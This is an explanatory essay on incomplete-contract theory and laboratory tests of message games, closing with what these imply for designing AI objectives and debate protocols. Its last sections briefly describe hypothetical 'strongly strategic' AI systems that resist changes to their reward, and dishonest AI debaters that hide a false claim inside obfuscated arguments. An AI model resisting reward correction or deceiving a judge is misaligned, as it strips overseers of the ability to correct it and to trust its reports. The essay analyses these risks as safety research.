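| | Taste A | Taste B | Taste C | Taste D | Taste E | Taste F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
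| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With tastes A, B and C, menus of one, two and three dishes score 4, 5 and 6. With tastes D, E and F, the same menus score 3, 5 and 6, so their ranking is the same.

Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and pasta, and the restaurant could add a coin toss between fish and steak. With tastes A, B and C, the new lottery adds nothing, because the menu scores 5 either way. With D, E and F, the new lottery raises the score from 4.5 to 5, because it suits someone with taste E. Her choice between the two menus therefore shows which set of tastes fits her. Dekel and colleagues prove that only one set can fit, provided she judges lotteries by expected utility under each taste.

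They also need an independence condition to get a formula that adds up tastes in this way. If she prefers one menu to another, she must still prefer it after mixing both with a third menu in the same proportion. In a 2007 corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman, Rustichini and Todd Sarver showed that the original conditions were not quite sufficient for this formula, and supplied a stronger continuity condition.

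### What her choices leave open

These conditions only require that her choices be consistent. Someone who books a table at a steakhouse without ever having considered that she might have a toothache can still satisfy all of them. The theorem therefore cannot show that the tastes she allows for include the one she will turn out to have.

Her choices do not reveal probabilities either. A 50% chance of preferring fish to steak by 10 units affects her choice of menu in the same way as a 10% chance of preferring it by 50. Dekel and colleagues suggest that money could distinguish the two cases if its value to her does not depend on her tastes. Suppose she must pay 20 extra if she orders fish. If she would prefer it by only 10, she will never order it, so having it on the menu is worth nothing to her. If she has a 10% chance of preferring it by 50, the option is worth 3, because she has a 10% chance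 of gaining 30. This is encouraging for Maskin and Tirole, whose simpler games measure payoffs in money, but Dekel and colleagues only sketch the idea and leave the necessary conditions for later work.

A more basic difficulty is that the diner knows every dish and is unsure only of her tastes, whereas Maskin and Tirole's parties know what the possible actions would be worth but cannot say what the actions are. Dekel and colleagues think the most interesting assumption to relax is that people know all the feasible actions. Their theorem also concerns only one person. They noted in their 1998 survey that nobody had yet extended Kreps's model to several people, so it gave no reason to expect two parties to share a forecast.

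It also matters whether she has these tastes in mind or only acts as if she did. She can write them into a contract on payoffs if she is aware of them, but she may have no list of payoffs to write down if the formula only summarises her behaviour. Dekel and colleagues take no position on which is true, but observe that Maskin and Tirole's mechanism does not seem usable in the second case.

### Forecasts that depend on the wording

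The irrelevance theorem also assumes that the parties' forecasts stay the same however the contract describes events. Zhao sets out a model by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin in which they do not. Take a homeowner who gives equal weight to fire, to lightning and to no damage when a policy lists all three. She then thinks damage has a two-thirds chance. If the policy mentions only "calamity", she may not think of everything the word covers, and the chance she gives it is

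(1 + α) / (2 + α)

where α measures how far she has lightning in mind. If α is 0, she has overlooked it completely and gives calamity a 50% chance. If α is 1, she gives it the full two-thirds. For a loss of 1,000, a risk-neutral homeowner would pay up to 667 for the policy that lists the causes, but only 500 for the other one if α is 0, although both pay out in exactly the same cases.

Zhao says that people do behave this way, and will pay more for flight insurance that lists terrorism, mechanical failure and "any other reasons" than for a policy that covers death for any reason. This is awkward for the theorem because a contract on payoffs resembles the policy that mentions only calamity. It specifies what happens if the homeowner loses 1,000 but names no causes, and naming them may be what makes her forecast accurate.

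### Parties who do not know the odds

Even people who know roughly what could happen may be unable to give it a probability. In an example from Dekel and colleagues' survey, someone can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti. The investment is worth 10, or −100 if there is a revolution. The umbrella is worth 5 in rain and 6 otherwise, or 5.5 on average if rain has an even chance. If she has not thought of a revolution, she may invest because she wrongly expects a certain payoff of 10.

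In Paolo Ghirardato's model, which the survey also covers, she knows that the investment could turn out either way but does not assign probabilities to the results. She gives a weight of a to the worst result and 1 − a to the best, so she values the investment at 10 − 110a and prefers the umbrella once a is above about 4%. People who avoid options because they do not know the odds are *ambiguity-averse*.

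Mukerji (1998), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Contractual Form*, applies this idea to the hold-up problem. To reward investments by both sides, a contract may have to pay the seller more when her investment seems to have worked and the buyer more when his does. Suppose a contract gives all the gains to the seller in one of two possible outcomes and all to the buyer in the other. Both know only that each outcome has a 40% to 60% chance. If the gains are 100, a cautious seller assumes the lowest chance of her outcome and values her side of the contract at 40. An equally cautious buyer does the same for his outcome, so he also values his side at 40. An equal split would give each of them 50 whatever the odds. Ignoring the cost of investing, the contract is better than an equal split only if it raises the gains from 100 to more than 125. Mukerji concludes that ambiguity-averse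 parties may prefer an incomplete contract, or even no contract.

This explains why parties might leave their contracts incomplete, but it does not make descriptions useful, because the parties in the illustration can describe both outcomes and still prefer not to use those descriptions. The loss from ambiguity also depends on the contract. Under the price formula in Maskin's game, the seller bears the uncertainty about the good's value and the buyer bears the uncertainty about its cost. If the lowest expected value and the highest expected cost could occur together, the parties' cautious valuations add up to the same total under this formula as under an equal split, so ambiguity is no reason to prefer the null contract.

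Dekel and colleagues doubt that anyone can distinguish aversion to unknown odds from aversion to unforeseen events. Daniel Ellsberg had shown that when people bet on unknown odds, they make reasonable-looking choices that no set of probabilities can explain. In their survey, Dekel and colleagues found no similar example of a sensible choice involving unforeseen events that the standard model of known payoffs cannot explain. Without such an example, critics of the theorem can call its premise implausible, but they can't point to a choice that refutes it.

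### When a new possibility appears

If people discover an event they had overlooked, they need a way to revise their forecasts. The usual method, Bayes's rule, removes possibilities that turn out to be false and scales up the probabilities of the rest, but it doesn't cover adding a new possibility. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that people do this by *reverse Bayesianism*, which leaves the relative likelihoods of the events they already knew about unchanged.

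Suppose the plant's owner thinks the coal has a 60% chance of being suitable and a 40% chance of containing too much sulphur. He then learns about ash and gives it a 20% chance. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other chances fall to 48% and 32%, which keeps them in the ratio of three to two. But the rule does not determine the 20%. If the mine's owner started with the same beliefs but gives ash a 50% chance, her other figures become 30% and 20%, so the two owners now disagree even though both followed the rule.

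Christoph Becker and colleagues tested reverse Bayesianism in two experiments, reported in 2020. They compared the relative likelihoods that people gave to known events before and after an unforeseen one occurred. They found no systematic departure from the rule, although the same people made familiar mistakes in ordinary Bayesian updating. Participants also differed in how well they anticipated that something unforeseen might happen. The results suggest that a surprise does not disrupt people's existing beliefs, but they support the irrelevance theorem less strongly, because the theorem requires the parties to know the possible payoffs when they sign, before any surprise.

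### How much foresight each side needs

Dekel and colleagues think it is inappropriate to assume that people correctly anticipate their future payoffs when contingencies are unforeseen. But they point out that Grossman, Hart and Moore also make this assumption. In the theory of ownership, the parties decide who will own the mine by comparing the total return under each arrangement, so the theory normally assumes that they share the correct distribution of payoffs.

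The basic hold-up argument requires less foresight than this. A risk-neutral seller deciding whether to do research only needs to know what it will bring her on average. If research adds 50 to the good's value for certain, or has a 10% chance of adding 500, her average return under the null contract is 25 either way. Maskin and Tirole's number-based contract, however, has to cover each possible pattern of payoffs. If the parties wrote it for goods worth 100 and 150, it would not cover a good worth 600. So a critic can consistently assume that people foresee the average payoff but not the list of possible payoffs. To that extent, the charge that the critics' assumptions conflict is too strong.

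However, Maskin's own game does not need such a list, because whatever the value and cost turn out to be, its price formula rewards both parties correctly for investing. The parties do not have to agree on any probabilities. The seller only has to forecast how her research affects the value, and the buyer only has to forecast how his input affects the cost.

The parties do need to know how large the payoffs could be, because the fines have to be large enough. Suppose that production costs 20 as before, but the good turns out to be worth 300. If both parties tell the truth, the price is 240 and the buyer still gets 60. If he falsely challenges the seller's announcement of her cost, he collects 100 from her, buys the good for just over 20 and pays a fine of 200. This leaves him with almost 180, while she loses about 100 in addition to what she spent on research. A fine of 100 for a challenged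 party, and 200 for a failed challenge, deters him only if the good is worth less than 180. Fines of 1,000 and 2,000 would deter him up to a value of 1,080, if the parties could afford them. The formula also assumes that trade will always be worthwhile, because it requires the seller to deliver even if the good is worth less than it costs to make.

Simpler contracts can require more precise forecasts. If the contract lets the buyer accept or refuse a design at a price of 110, and the design turns out to be worth 105, he will refuse it and the gains from trade will be lost. Tirole imagines a debate in which a defender of incomplete contracts raises this objection and an opponent replies that the model should include the uncertainty from the start. That reply works only if the parties know how uncertain they are.

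Maskin and Tirole use shared probabilities in their general results mainly to show that the parties lose nothing when a contract cannot distinguish between equivalent states. In the earlier example, a coin toss could replace payments of 10 in one state and 30 in the other because both parties thought the states equally likely. If the buyer gives the first state an 80% chance and the seller gives it 20%, the buyer expects to pay 14 under the original contract and the seller expects to receive 26. With a fair coin, both expect a payment of 20, so each expects to be 6 worse off. But describing the states would only have let them bet against each other, and they cannot both be right to expect a gain from that. If they shared wrong probabilities, they would not notice any loss.

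In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Ken Binmore notes that Leonard Savage, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability, thought it valid only in a "small world", where people can always consider the consequences before they act. A contract to buy a known component might meet that condition, but a research contract usually would not. Maskin himself suggests that limits on people's ability to forecast could explain why contracts are incomplete, though in 2002 he knew of no useful model that captured those limits realistically. Such a model would have to explain why parties can forecast well enough to fear hold-up but not well enough to set an upper limit on the good's possible value.

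## Whether people play message games as theory predicts

In laboratory experiments on message games, participants don't have to forecast what a good may be worth, because the researchers tell them the possible values and how likely each one is. The researchers then see whether people play as the theory predicts. Maskin and Tirole's games assume that the players reason backwards from the last stage, believe that the other party does the same, care only about their own payoffs, and both know what the good is worth. Experiments have found problems with all four assumptions, but some of these problems matter much more than others.

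### Games with too many stages

The earliest tests used a type of game devised by Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima, which splits one decision into many small stages and fines the first player who cheats. Suppose that cheating on the whole decision would be worth 60 to a player and the fine is 10. The fine does not prevent cheating if the game has four stages, because cheating at one of them is worth 15, but it is large enough if the game has eight, because cheating at one is then worth only 7.5. Neither player then wants to be the first to cheat. If each expects the other to start at stage 5, each does better to wait until stage 6, and so on until neither cheats at all. But the players have to follow this reasoning through every stage.

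Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas tested games of this kind in 1996. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues report that versions with eight and twelve stages did worse than one with four, although in theory honesty is the better choice only in the longer versions. In 2002, Elena Katok, Sefton and Yavas concluded that people carry out only a few steps of the backward reasoning the theory assumes, whether the players move in turn or at the same time.

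This is not necessarily a problem for Maskin's game, which has only three stages. Option contracts like Nöldeke and Schmidt's are simpler still. Aghion and colleagues cite 2011 work by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz as showing that these contracts are promising when only one party invests, even if the parties can renegotiate. Aghion's team tested a three-stage game anyway, because harder problems need such games, and a game that fails in a simple setting will probably fail in a complicated one.

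### Buyers who expect to be punished for honesty

Their main experiment involved 348 undergraduates at the University of Melbourne in 2009. Each student remained a buyer or a seller for all 20 rounds, ten of them with full information, and changed partners every round. The students earned an average of 51 Australian dollars (about 41 US dollars) for an hour and a half.

In each round, the good was worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, with equal odds, and cost the seller nothing. The buyer announced one of these values. If the seller accepted the announcement, he paid half of it. If she challenged it, he paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the good at 25 if he had announced 20, or at 75 if he had announced 70. If he bought it, she received his fine as well as the price. If he refused, she also paid a fine of 25 and nobody got the good. These are the payoffs when the good is worth 70:

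| Buyer announces | What happens next | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | No challenge | 35 | 35 |
| 70 | Challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
| 70 | Challenge, buyer buys at 75 | −30 | 100 |
| 20 | No challenge | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | Challenge, buyer buys at 25 | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | Challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |

A buyer who reasons backwards sees that if he lies, the seller will challenge him and he will then buy at 25. That would leave him with 20 instead of the 35 he gets by telling the truth, so he tells the truth.

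When both parties knew the value, they played the last two stages almost exactly as predicted. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and only 4.1% of truthful announcements of 70. Buyers accepted the offer more than 90% of the time after a lie and never after a truthful announcement of 70. Yet buyers with a good worth 70 lied by announcing 20 in 30.8% of cases, and still did so about 25% of the time in the last four rounds. In longer sessions of 30 or 40 rounds, the rate was close to 40% at the end.

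To find out why, Aghion and colleagues ran those longer sessions with 90 new participants and paid the buyers for accurate estimates of how often sellers would challenge them. The estimates were far too pessimistic about honesty and too optimistic about lying. The last two columns here follow from the payoffs above, if the buyer makes the best choice after a challenge:

| | Chance of a challenge after the truth | Chance of a challenge after a lie | Buyer's average payoff from the truth | Buyer's average payoff from a lie |
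|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0% | 100% | 35 | 20 |
| What sellers did | 9.1% | 85.0% | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| What buyers expected, on average | 30.4% | 58.7% | 16.8 | 36.5 |

So the theory fails in assuming that each party believes the other is rational. Sellers were mostly rational, but buyers did not rely on that. Even buyers with accurate beliefs would have gained only 3.5 on average by telling the truth, because a few mistaken challenges remove most of honesty's theoretical advantage.

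Experience did not correct these beliefs for everyone. A buyer who always lies never finds out what happens to buyers who tell the truth, and about 27% of the buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds. They accounted for nearly two thirds of all lies.

The honesty of so many buyers is more surprising. In 73% of the cases in which buyers told the truth, their own estimates implied that a lie would have paid better. Some of this may be measurement error, since someone who thinks the chance of a challenge is close to zero can hardly give too low a number. But it suggests that much of the honesty came from a dislike of lying, and less of it from the fines. The assumption that people are selfish also failed, but this helped the game by making buyers more honest.

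Aghion and colleagues then tested the role of fear directly by forbidding sellers to challenge an announcement of 70. With full information, the rate of lying fell by 15.6 percentage points overall, and to 7.1% among people who had already played ten rounds with less reliable information. The ban works only in simple cases, roughly those where only one party's preferences depend on the state or the two parties' preferences always change together. In Maskin's game, both parties' announcements have to be open to challenge. If the good could have many values, the ban would protect only a buyer who announced the highest one.

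### What the lies cost

The lies did less harm than their frequency suggests. A seller who catches a lie gets 50, more than the 35 she would have got if the buyer had told the truth. If 90% of justified challenges succeed, the observed rates give her an average of about 35 from a good worth 70 and about 9 from a good worth 20. The difference is 26, compared with 25 if everyone told the truth. The buyer bears almost the whole loss, because his average payoff from the better good falls from 35 to about 28. If the seller could have improved the good through research, the lies would hardly have changed her incentive to do so.

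However, the experiment had no research stage, and its price rule would not have solved the hold-up problem even if everyone had played perfectly. The price was half of the good's value, which the seller would have received from an equal split without a contract. Aghion and colleagues chose this price to keep concerns about fairness from affecting play. A contract that fully rewarded the seller for improving the good would have to raise the price by 50 instead of 25. The buyer would then gain twice as much from an unchallenged lie, and might well resent paying for the whole improvement.

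### Small doubts about the value

In the other ten rounds of each session, the participants had slightly unreliable information. The good was a sealed container of 20 coloured balls. With full information, the balls in the more valuable container were all red and those in the other were all blue. In the noisy rounds, one or two of the 20 balls had the wrong colour. The buyer and the seller each privately saw one ball drawn from the container. When a single ball had the wrong colour, they still saw the same colour about 90% of the time.

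Theory now predicts that players won't all be honest. Suppose everyone reports what they saw. If a buyer saw blue, announced 20 and was challenged, he would conclude that the seller saw red. Either of them could be wrong, so the container is worth 45 on average and he should buy it at 25. But then a seller who saw blue would also gain by challenging him, since she would collect his fine and a higher price.

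| | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer sees red but announces 20 | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Seller sees red and challenges an announcement of 20 | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Seller sees blue and challenges an announcement of 20 | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyer sees blue, announces 20 and accepts after a challenge | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

Lies became more common and did not decline with practice. The share of buyers who thought a seller would always challenge a lie fell from 42.4% without noise to 25.4% with it, and the share who thought a seller would never challenge the truth fell from 48.1% to 36.1%.

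The failure here is in shared information, but it does not fit the simplest version of the theory. Aghion and colleagues concentrate on an equilibrium with selfish players and 5% noise. In it, buyers never lie, and sellers challenge an announcement of 20 in 66% of cases when they have seen red and in 28.5% of cases when they have seen blue. The 28.5% figure is fairly close to what happened, but the prediction about lies is completely wrong. To explain the lies, Aghion and colleagues add a mild wish to retaliate. Buyers who resent a challenge will refuse the good unless they are confident of its value, which makes challenging riskier for sellers and so makes lying safer for buyers.

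Forbidding challenges to an announcement of 70 helped less than it did with full information. Buyers who had already played ten rounds without noise still lied 27% of the time at 10% noise, so fear of unjustified challenges cannot explain all the lies in the noisy rounds.

Aghion and colleagues also ran sessions with 82 people in which only 1% of the signals were wrong. Buyers lied roughly as often as when 5% were wrong, although sellers made about half as many unjustified challenges. This supports the theorem that small errors in the parties' knowledge can undermine a message game. It also suggests that people react more to whether there is doubt than to how much there is. If so, a firm could not fix the game just by measuring quality more accurately.

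### Retaliation against justified challenges

A buyer caught lying can still hurt the seller by refusing the good, which makes her challenge fail. Aghion and colleagues deliberately made refusal expensive. If the good is worth 70, refusing it costs the buyer 45 and the seller 75, so he gives up 0.60 for every 1 she loses. They compare this to turning down $3.75 out of $10 in an ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Students almost never turn down an offer that large.

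Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* that large fines provoke retaliation against legitimate challenges. They say in the online appendix that the game's key weakness is sellers' reluctance to challenge lies.

They explain this with a model in which people compare what they expect to receive with what the price rule was meant to give them. Someone who expects less because of the other party's behaviour is aggrieved, and will give up some money to reduce the other party's payoff. Even a liar can be aggrieved when a challenge leaves him with less than the intended price would have. A fully aggrieved buyer refuses the good if the amount he would give up to cost the seller 1 is more than

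(v − p) / (p + F_B + F_S)

where v is the good's true value, p is the price he can buy at after the challenge, and F_B and F_S are the fines on the buyer and the seller. Larger fines make this fraction smaller, because the same refusal does the seller more damage. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates from an earlier version of the study by Fehr and his co-authors that participants would give up between 0.17 and 0.46.

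| Game | What refusing costs the buyer | What it costs the seller | Buyer's cost per 1 lost by the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues' game | 45 | 75 | 0.60 |
| The same game with fines of 100 | 45 | 225 | 0.20 |
| Maskin's game, improved good offered at 125 | 25 | 305 | 0.08 |

The last row uses the figures from the running example. Once the seller has caught the buyer in a lie, she ends up with 205 if he buys and loses 100 if he refuses. Even if she offered the good at just over 100, the lowest price that still exposes the lie, refusing would cost him only about 0.18 for each 1 she lost. Most of the estimated range lies above 0.18. So if real buyers behaved like these students, many of those caught in a lie would refuse, and her challenge would fail.

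Smaller fines reduce the temptation to retaliate but make lying more attractive. In Aghion and colleagues' game, fines of 11 would raise the buyer's cost of retaliation to 0.96 for each 1 the seller lost, which should stop nearly everyone. But a buyer who lied and was challenged would then end up with 34 instead of the 35 he gets by telling the truth, so even a slight doubt about the seller's rationality would make him lie. The difficulty grows when the good can have many values, because the offer after a challenge has to be above the announced value but below the next one up. If the values were 20, 30, 40 and so on, a buyer who understated his value by one step would give up at most 10 by refusing the offer. With fines of 25, retaliation would cost him at most 0.14 for each 1 the seller lost.

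A seller who expects the buyer to refuse will not challenge him unless she is angry enough herself. In Aghion and colleagues' game, if she challenges a lie and he refuses, she gets −25 instead of 10, a loss of 35, and costs him 85. She therefore challenges only if she would give up more than 0.41 to cost him 1. Fehr and colleagues prove that every game of this type has the same weakness if the price depends on the value. For each such game, there is some mixture of vengeful and forgiving people for which buyers sometimes lie in every equilibrium, even if buyers and sellers are equally likely to be vengeful.

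This does more damage than the buyers' pessimism did. Sellers who reliably challenged lies gained from them, but sellers who are afraid to challenge get only 10 for a good worth 70 when the buyer lies. They would get the same for a good worth 20, so they have no reason to improve it. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that most participants opted out of the game when they had the choice. This is some of the best evidence on why firms don't write such contracts, because the participants avoided a message game even though neither the law nor an inability to forecast prevented them from using it.

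The redesigns in the 2014 version did poorly, but Fehr and colleagues report in 2021 that a new *retaliatory-seller* mechanism produced high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. It makes the seller feel aggrieved exactly when she ought to challenge, so that her wish to hit back outweighs her fear of the buyer's retaliation. The assumption that players are selfish had failed, and the new mechanism cleverly exploits that failure. The right game therefore depends on the players' temperaments as well as their payoffs, whereas Maskin and Tirole's parties only have to know the payoffs.

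### Reporting at the same time

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, instead use *simultaneous-report* mechanisms, in which the parties report at the same time and a second stage settles any disagreement. The theory requires only *initial rationalizability*, which roughly means that players start out believing that everyone is rational but may believe anything once something surprises them. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is more demanding because it requires players to expect correct play even after someone has made a mistake.

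An illustrative game shows the advantage of reporting at the same time. As before, the good is worth 70 or 20. The buyer and the seller both report its value, and if they agree, they trade at half that value. If they disagree, the buyer pays 40 and may then buy the good at 45. The seller receives the 40 if the buyer's choice fits her report. If it does not, an outsider receives the 40 and the seller pays the outsider another 40.

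| Good's value | Buyer's report | Seller's payoff if she reports 70 | Seller's payoff if she reports 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 35 | 5 |
| 70 | 20 | 85 | 10 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | −40 | 10 |

As long as the buyer makes a sensible choice at the end, the seller does best to report the true value, whatever the buyer reports. If the good is worth 70 and the buyer expects the seller to say so, the buyer gets 35 by telling the truth and loses 15 by lying.

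This game also limits what the buyer can fear. In the Melbourne experiment, the average buyer thought that a seller had a 30% chance of challenging the truth and a 41% chance of letting a lie pass. He could hold both beliefs because the seller moved after hearing his report. In this game, she reports before she knows what he has said, so the chance that she contradicts an honest report of 70 is the same as the chance that she goes along with a false report of 20. He expects to earn more by telling the truth as long as he thinks that chance is below 40%.

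Reporting at the same time may also help with noise. If the seller has seen a red ball, a low announcement from the buyer cannot make her doubt it before she reports, because she has not heard it yet. In this simple game, though, the buyer could still learn something from her report before he decides whether to buy.

Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanisms still work when information is slightly incomplete, and argue that they also work under many different assumptions about how people reason. In their experiment, one of these mechanisms did well at producing honest reports, whether or not the parties knew the value exactly. They also applied it to a two-sided hold-up problem, in which both parties invest before they trade, and report that it can lead to efficient investment. This is the most encouraging result for Maskin and Tirole, because it concerns the problem their contracts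 are meant to solve. Given this evidence that some message games work, the next question is whether firms would find and adopt them.

A preference for honesty may make these games easier to design. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Navin Kartik, Olivier Tercieux and Richard Holden, who found that simple games requiring only two rounds of reasoning can be enough when the parties are known to have this preference. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) also deals with honest reporting, but in a mechanism where the truth is the best report whatever other people do, and nobody has to predict a challenge or decide whether to make one.

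### Strangers and business partners

The students did not write the contracts they played under. Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that parties who design their own contract would talk about how to play the game, which might remove the fear that honesty will be punished. Aghion and colleagues agree that this is important and propose testing it. The idea is more plausible because communication reduced resentment in one experiment on flexible contracts. Firms can also take legal advice and practise the game beforehand.

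But firms that trade repeatedly have other ways to retaliate, such as cancelling orders, whereas the students in the Melbourne experiment met each partner at most once in each half of a session. Larger stakes may not help either. They give firms more reason to think carefully, but they also require larger fines, so anyone who doubts the other party's rationality has more to lose.

### An experiment on forecasting and play together

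In the Melbourne experiment, every participant knew from the start that the good would be worth either 70 or 20. Nobody had to imagine a good that did not yet exist, or decide how large the fines had to be for a good of unknown value. Experiments like this test whether people can play a message game, but not whether they can forecast payoffs from events they cannot describe.

To test both, researchers could let the value arise from use. For example, the seller could build an aid, such as a set of instructions or a small program, to help the buyer solve an unfamiliar kind of puzzle for money. They would sign a contract before either had seen the puzzles, and the seller could then pay to study the puzzles before building the aid. Both would then watch the buyer try the aid. Its value would be what he earned in the trial, and he would keep those earnings only if he bought it.

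Half of the pairs would receive a record of what earlier aids had been worth, with and without study, but no description of the aids. The other half would have to make their own forecasts. Within each half, some pairs would report the value through a message game. For the others, a computer would record the buyer's earnings and apply the contract's price formula to them.

| | Record of earlier values | Own forecasts |
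|---|---|---|
| Computer records the value | Neither difficulty | Forecasting only |
| Parties play a message game | Play only | Both difficulties |

If sellers paid to study the puzzles only when they had the record, even when the computer did the reporting, the main obstacle would be poor forecasting. If they stopped studying whenever there was a message game, the problem would be how people play it. Pairs who faced both problems might do worse than either alone would suggest, for instance because they set the fines too low for an aid that turned out to be worth ten times what they expected. Asking pairs to choose the fines before they saw the puzzles would show how often that happens.

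To test the irrelevance theorem itself, the researchers would need one more group, which would see descriptions of the earlier aids as well as their values and could use those descriptions in the contract. Maskin and Tirole's theorem implies that this group would do no better than the pairs who knew only the values. If it did better even with the computer doing the reporting, mistakes in the message game could not explain the difference. The researchers could then check whether the descriptions had improved the parties' forecasts.

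## What each position implies for designers of AI objectives

The designer of an AI system also has to decide how it should behave in situations that nobody has described. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a worker contracted to do the same. Neither the reward nor the contract mentions vases. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over. The worker walks around it, because she knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks it.

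Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to fill the gaps in their rewards as people fill the gaps in contracts, by predicting what a community would punish. They cite Maskin and Tirole's 1999 paper only once, to support the point that parties cannot always describe or verify a contingency. They never discuss the irrelevance theorem, so they do not consider whether a designer could get around missing descriptions of contingencies by specifying payoffs.

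One of their suggestions comes close, though. Economists sometimes solve an incentive problem by selling the firm to the agent, who then keeps whatever it earns. The equivalent for AI is a reward based on wider results. A system that tags photographs for a social network might earn reward for the network's growth and advertising revenue as well as for correct tags, and lose reward for bad publicity. An offensive tag would then reduce its reward even if nobody had foreseen that kind of mistake.

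Later work makes the comparison more formal. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper as mostly a conceptual framework and sets up an optimisation problem with a language model as the agent. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) define a contract as an action by the model and a function that scores each response to each prompt.

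### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model cannot turn down a reward function the way a seller can turn down a bad contract. Stanczak and colleagues say that a model implicitly rejects the contract if it fails to converge on the desired output, but that seems closer to a malfunction than a refusal. They also warn against taking the contract metaphor too literally, because it suggests an agreement between clearly defined parties and can hide conflicts among the people the system affects.

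The developer is both a party to this contract and its enforcer. A training program applies the reward automatically, so the developer doesn't need a court to uphold a penalty. The reward can depend only on what the program can measure or a human grader can judge, rather than on what a court can verify. But the reward usually has no effect after training ends, so a deployed robot that breaks a vase typically receives no penalty.

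Fines work in Maskin's game because the parties have money they would rather keep. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think penalties imposed from outside are difficult to transfer to AI, and would prefer a system that itself counts an action as a loss if it predicts that people would judge the action wrongful. In training, a penalty works by changing what the system does later. Such a penalty avoids two problems with Maskin's fines, because the system can't run out of reward and no outsider has to receive the reward it loses.

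Renegotiation also seems different, because a designer who discovers a mistake can normally just rewrite the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect something like bargaining only with what they call *strongly strategic* systems, which could resist a change to their reward and might have to be "bought out" of the old one.

The comparison is weakest on what each side knows. Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the state before they report it, but a deployed system may meet situations that its designer never sees. The designer could watch everything the system does, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that tight control over an agent undermines the benefit of delegating to it. The two sides may also understand the task differently. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal who knows how the environment works and an agent with a different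 model of it. The principal offers contracts partly to learn which model the agent has, but this method assumes a finite list of possible models. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that when a person and a robot model a task differently, there may be no single reward function that meets the person's expectations under both models.

### A procedure for settling the facts afterwards

A designer who accepts the irrelevance theorem would put less effort into describing situations in advance and more into a procedure that brings out the relevant facts once a situation arises. The closest existing procedure is *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human judge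 decides which gave the most true and useful information.

In debate, as in Maskin's game, one side makes a claim, the other can challenge it, and a simple test settles the dispute. This comparison is an interpretation, since the theory of debate comes from computer science. Stanczak and colleagues list debate among contractual methods, but they liken it to lawyers arguing in court.

In Maskin's game, a party's choice between two offers shows whether its claim was true. This test doesn't work in debate, because a debater wants to win whether or not its claim is true. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, the states in which the claim is true and in which it is false are equivalent as far as the debaters' preferences go, so their choices alone cannot reveal which has occurred. Debate therefore needs a judge who can check something for herself. The weakness of Maskin's fines was that both parties could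 benefit from cancelling a result. Debate avoids this problem because one debater's loss is the other's gain.

Irving and colleagues show that debate can in principle greatly extend what a judge with limited time can decide. If she reads an answer on its own, she can settle only questions that have a short, checkable proof. With perfect play, debate lets her settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. In a first experiment, two systems took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

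Perfect play may be infeasible, because in the original theory the honest debater might need an exponentially long computation to defend a true claim. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially more. A harder problem is the *obfuscated argument*, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is wrong, and neither debater can feasibly work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this by having the second debater give probabilities for the smaller claims.

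*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler solution. In its example, an AI called Alice defends a claim that is true if most papers in a field are correct and support it. She lists two thirds of the papers as meeting that description. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly on her list. Her opponent, Bob, doesn't need to know beforehand where the mistakes are, because a paper picked at random from her list has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of being one of them.

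If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, Bob might have had to check all 50, since a single error would overturn the majority. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that an argument is this fragile. If checking a paper requires another argument of the same kind, the debate continues on that paper. With three such layers, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of reaching at least one. Checking every branch of three layers with 99 papers each would mean judging about 970,000 claims.

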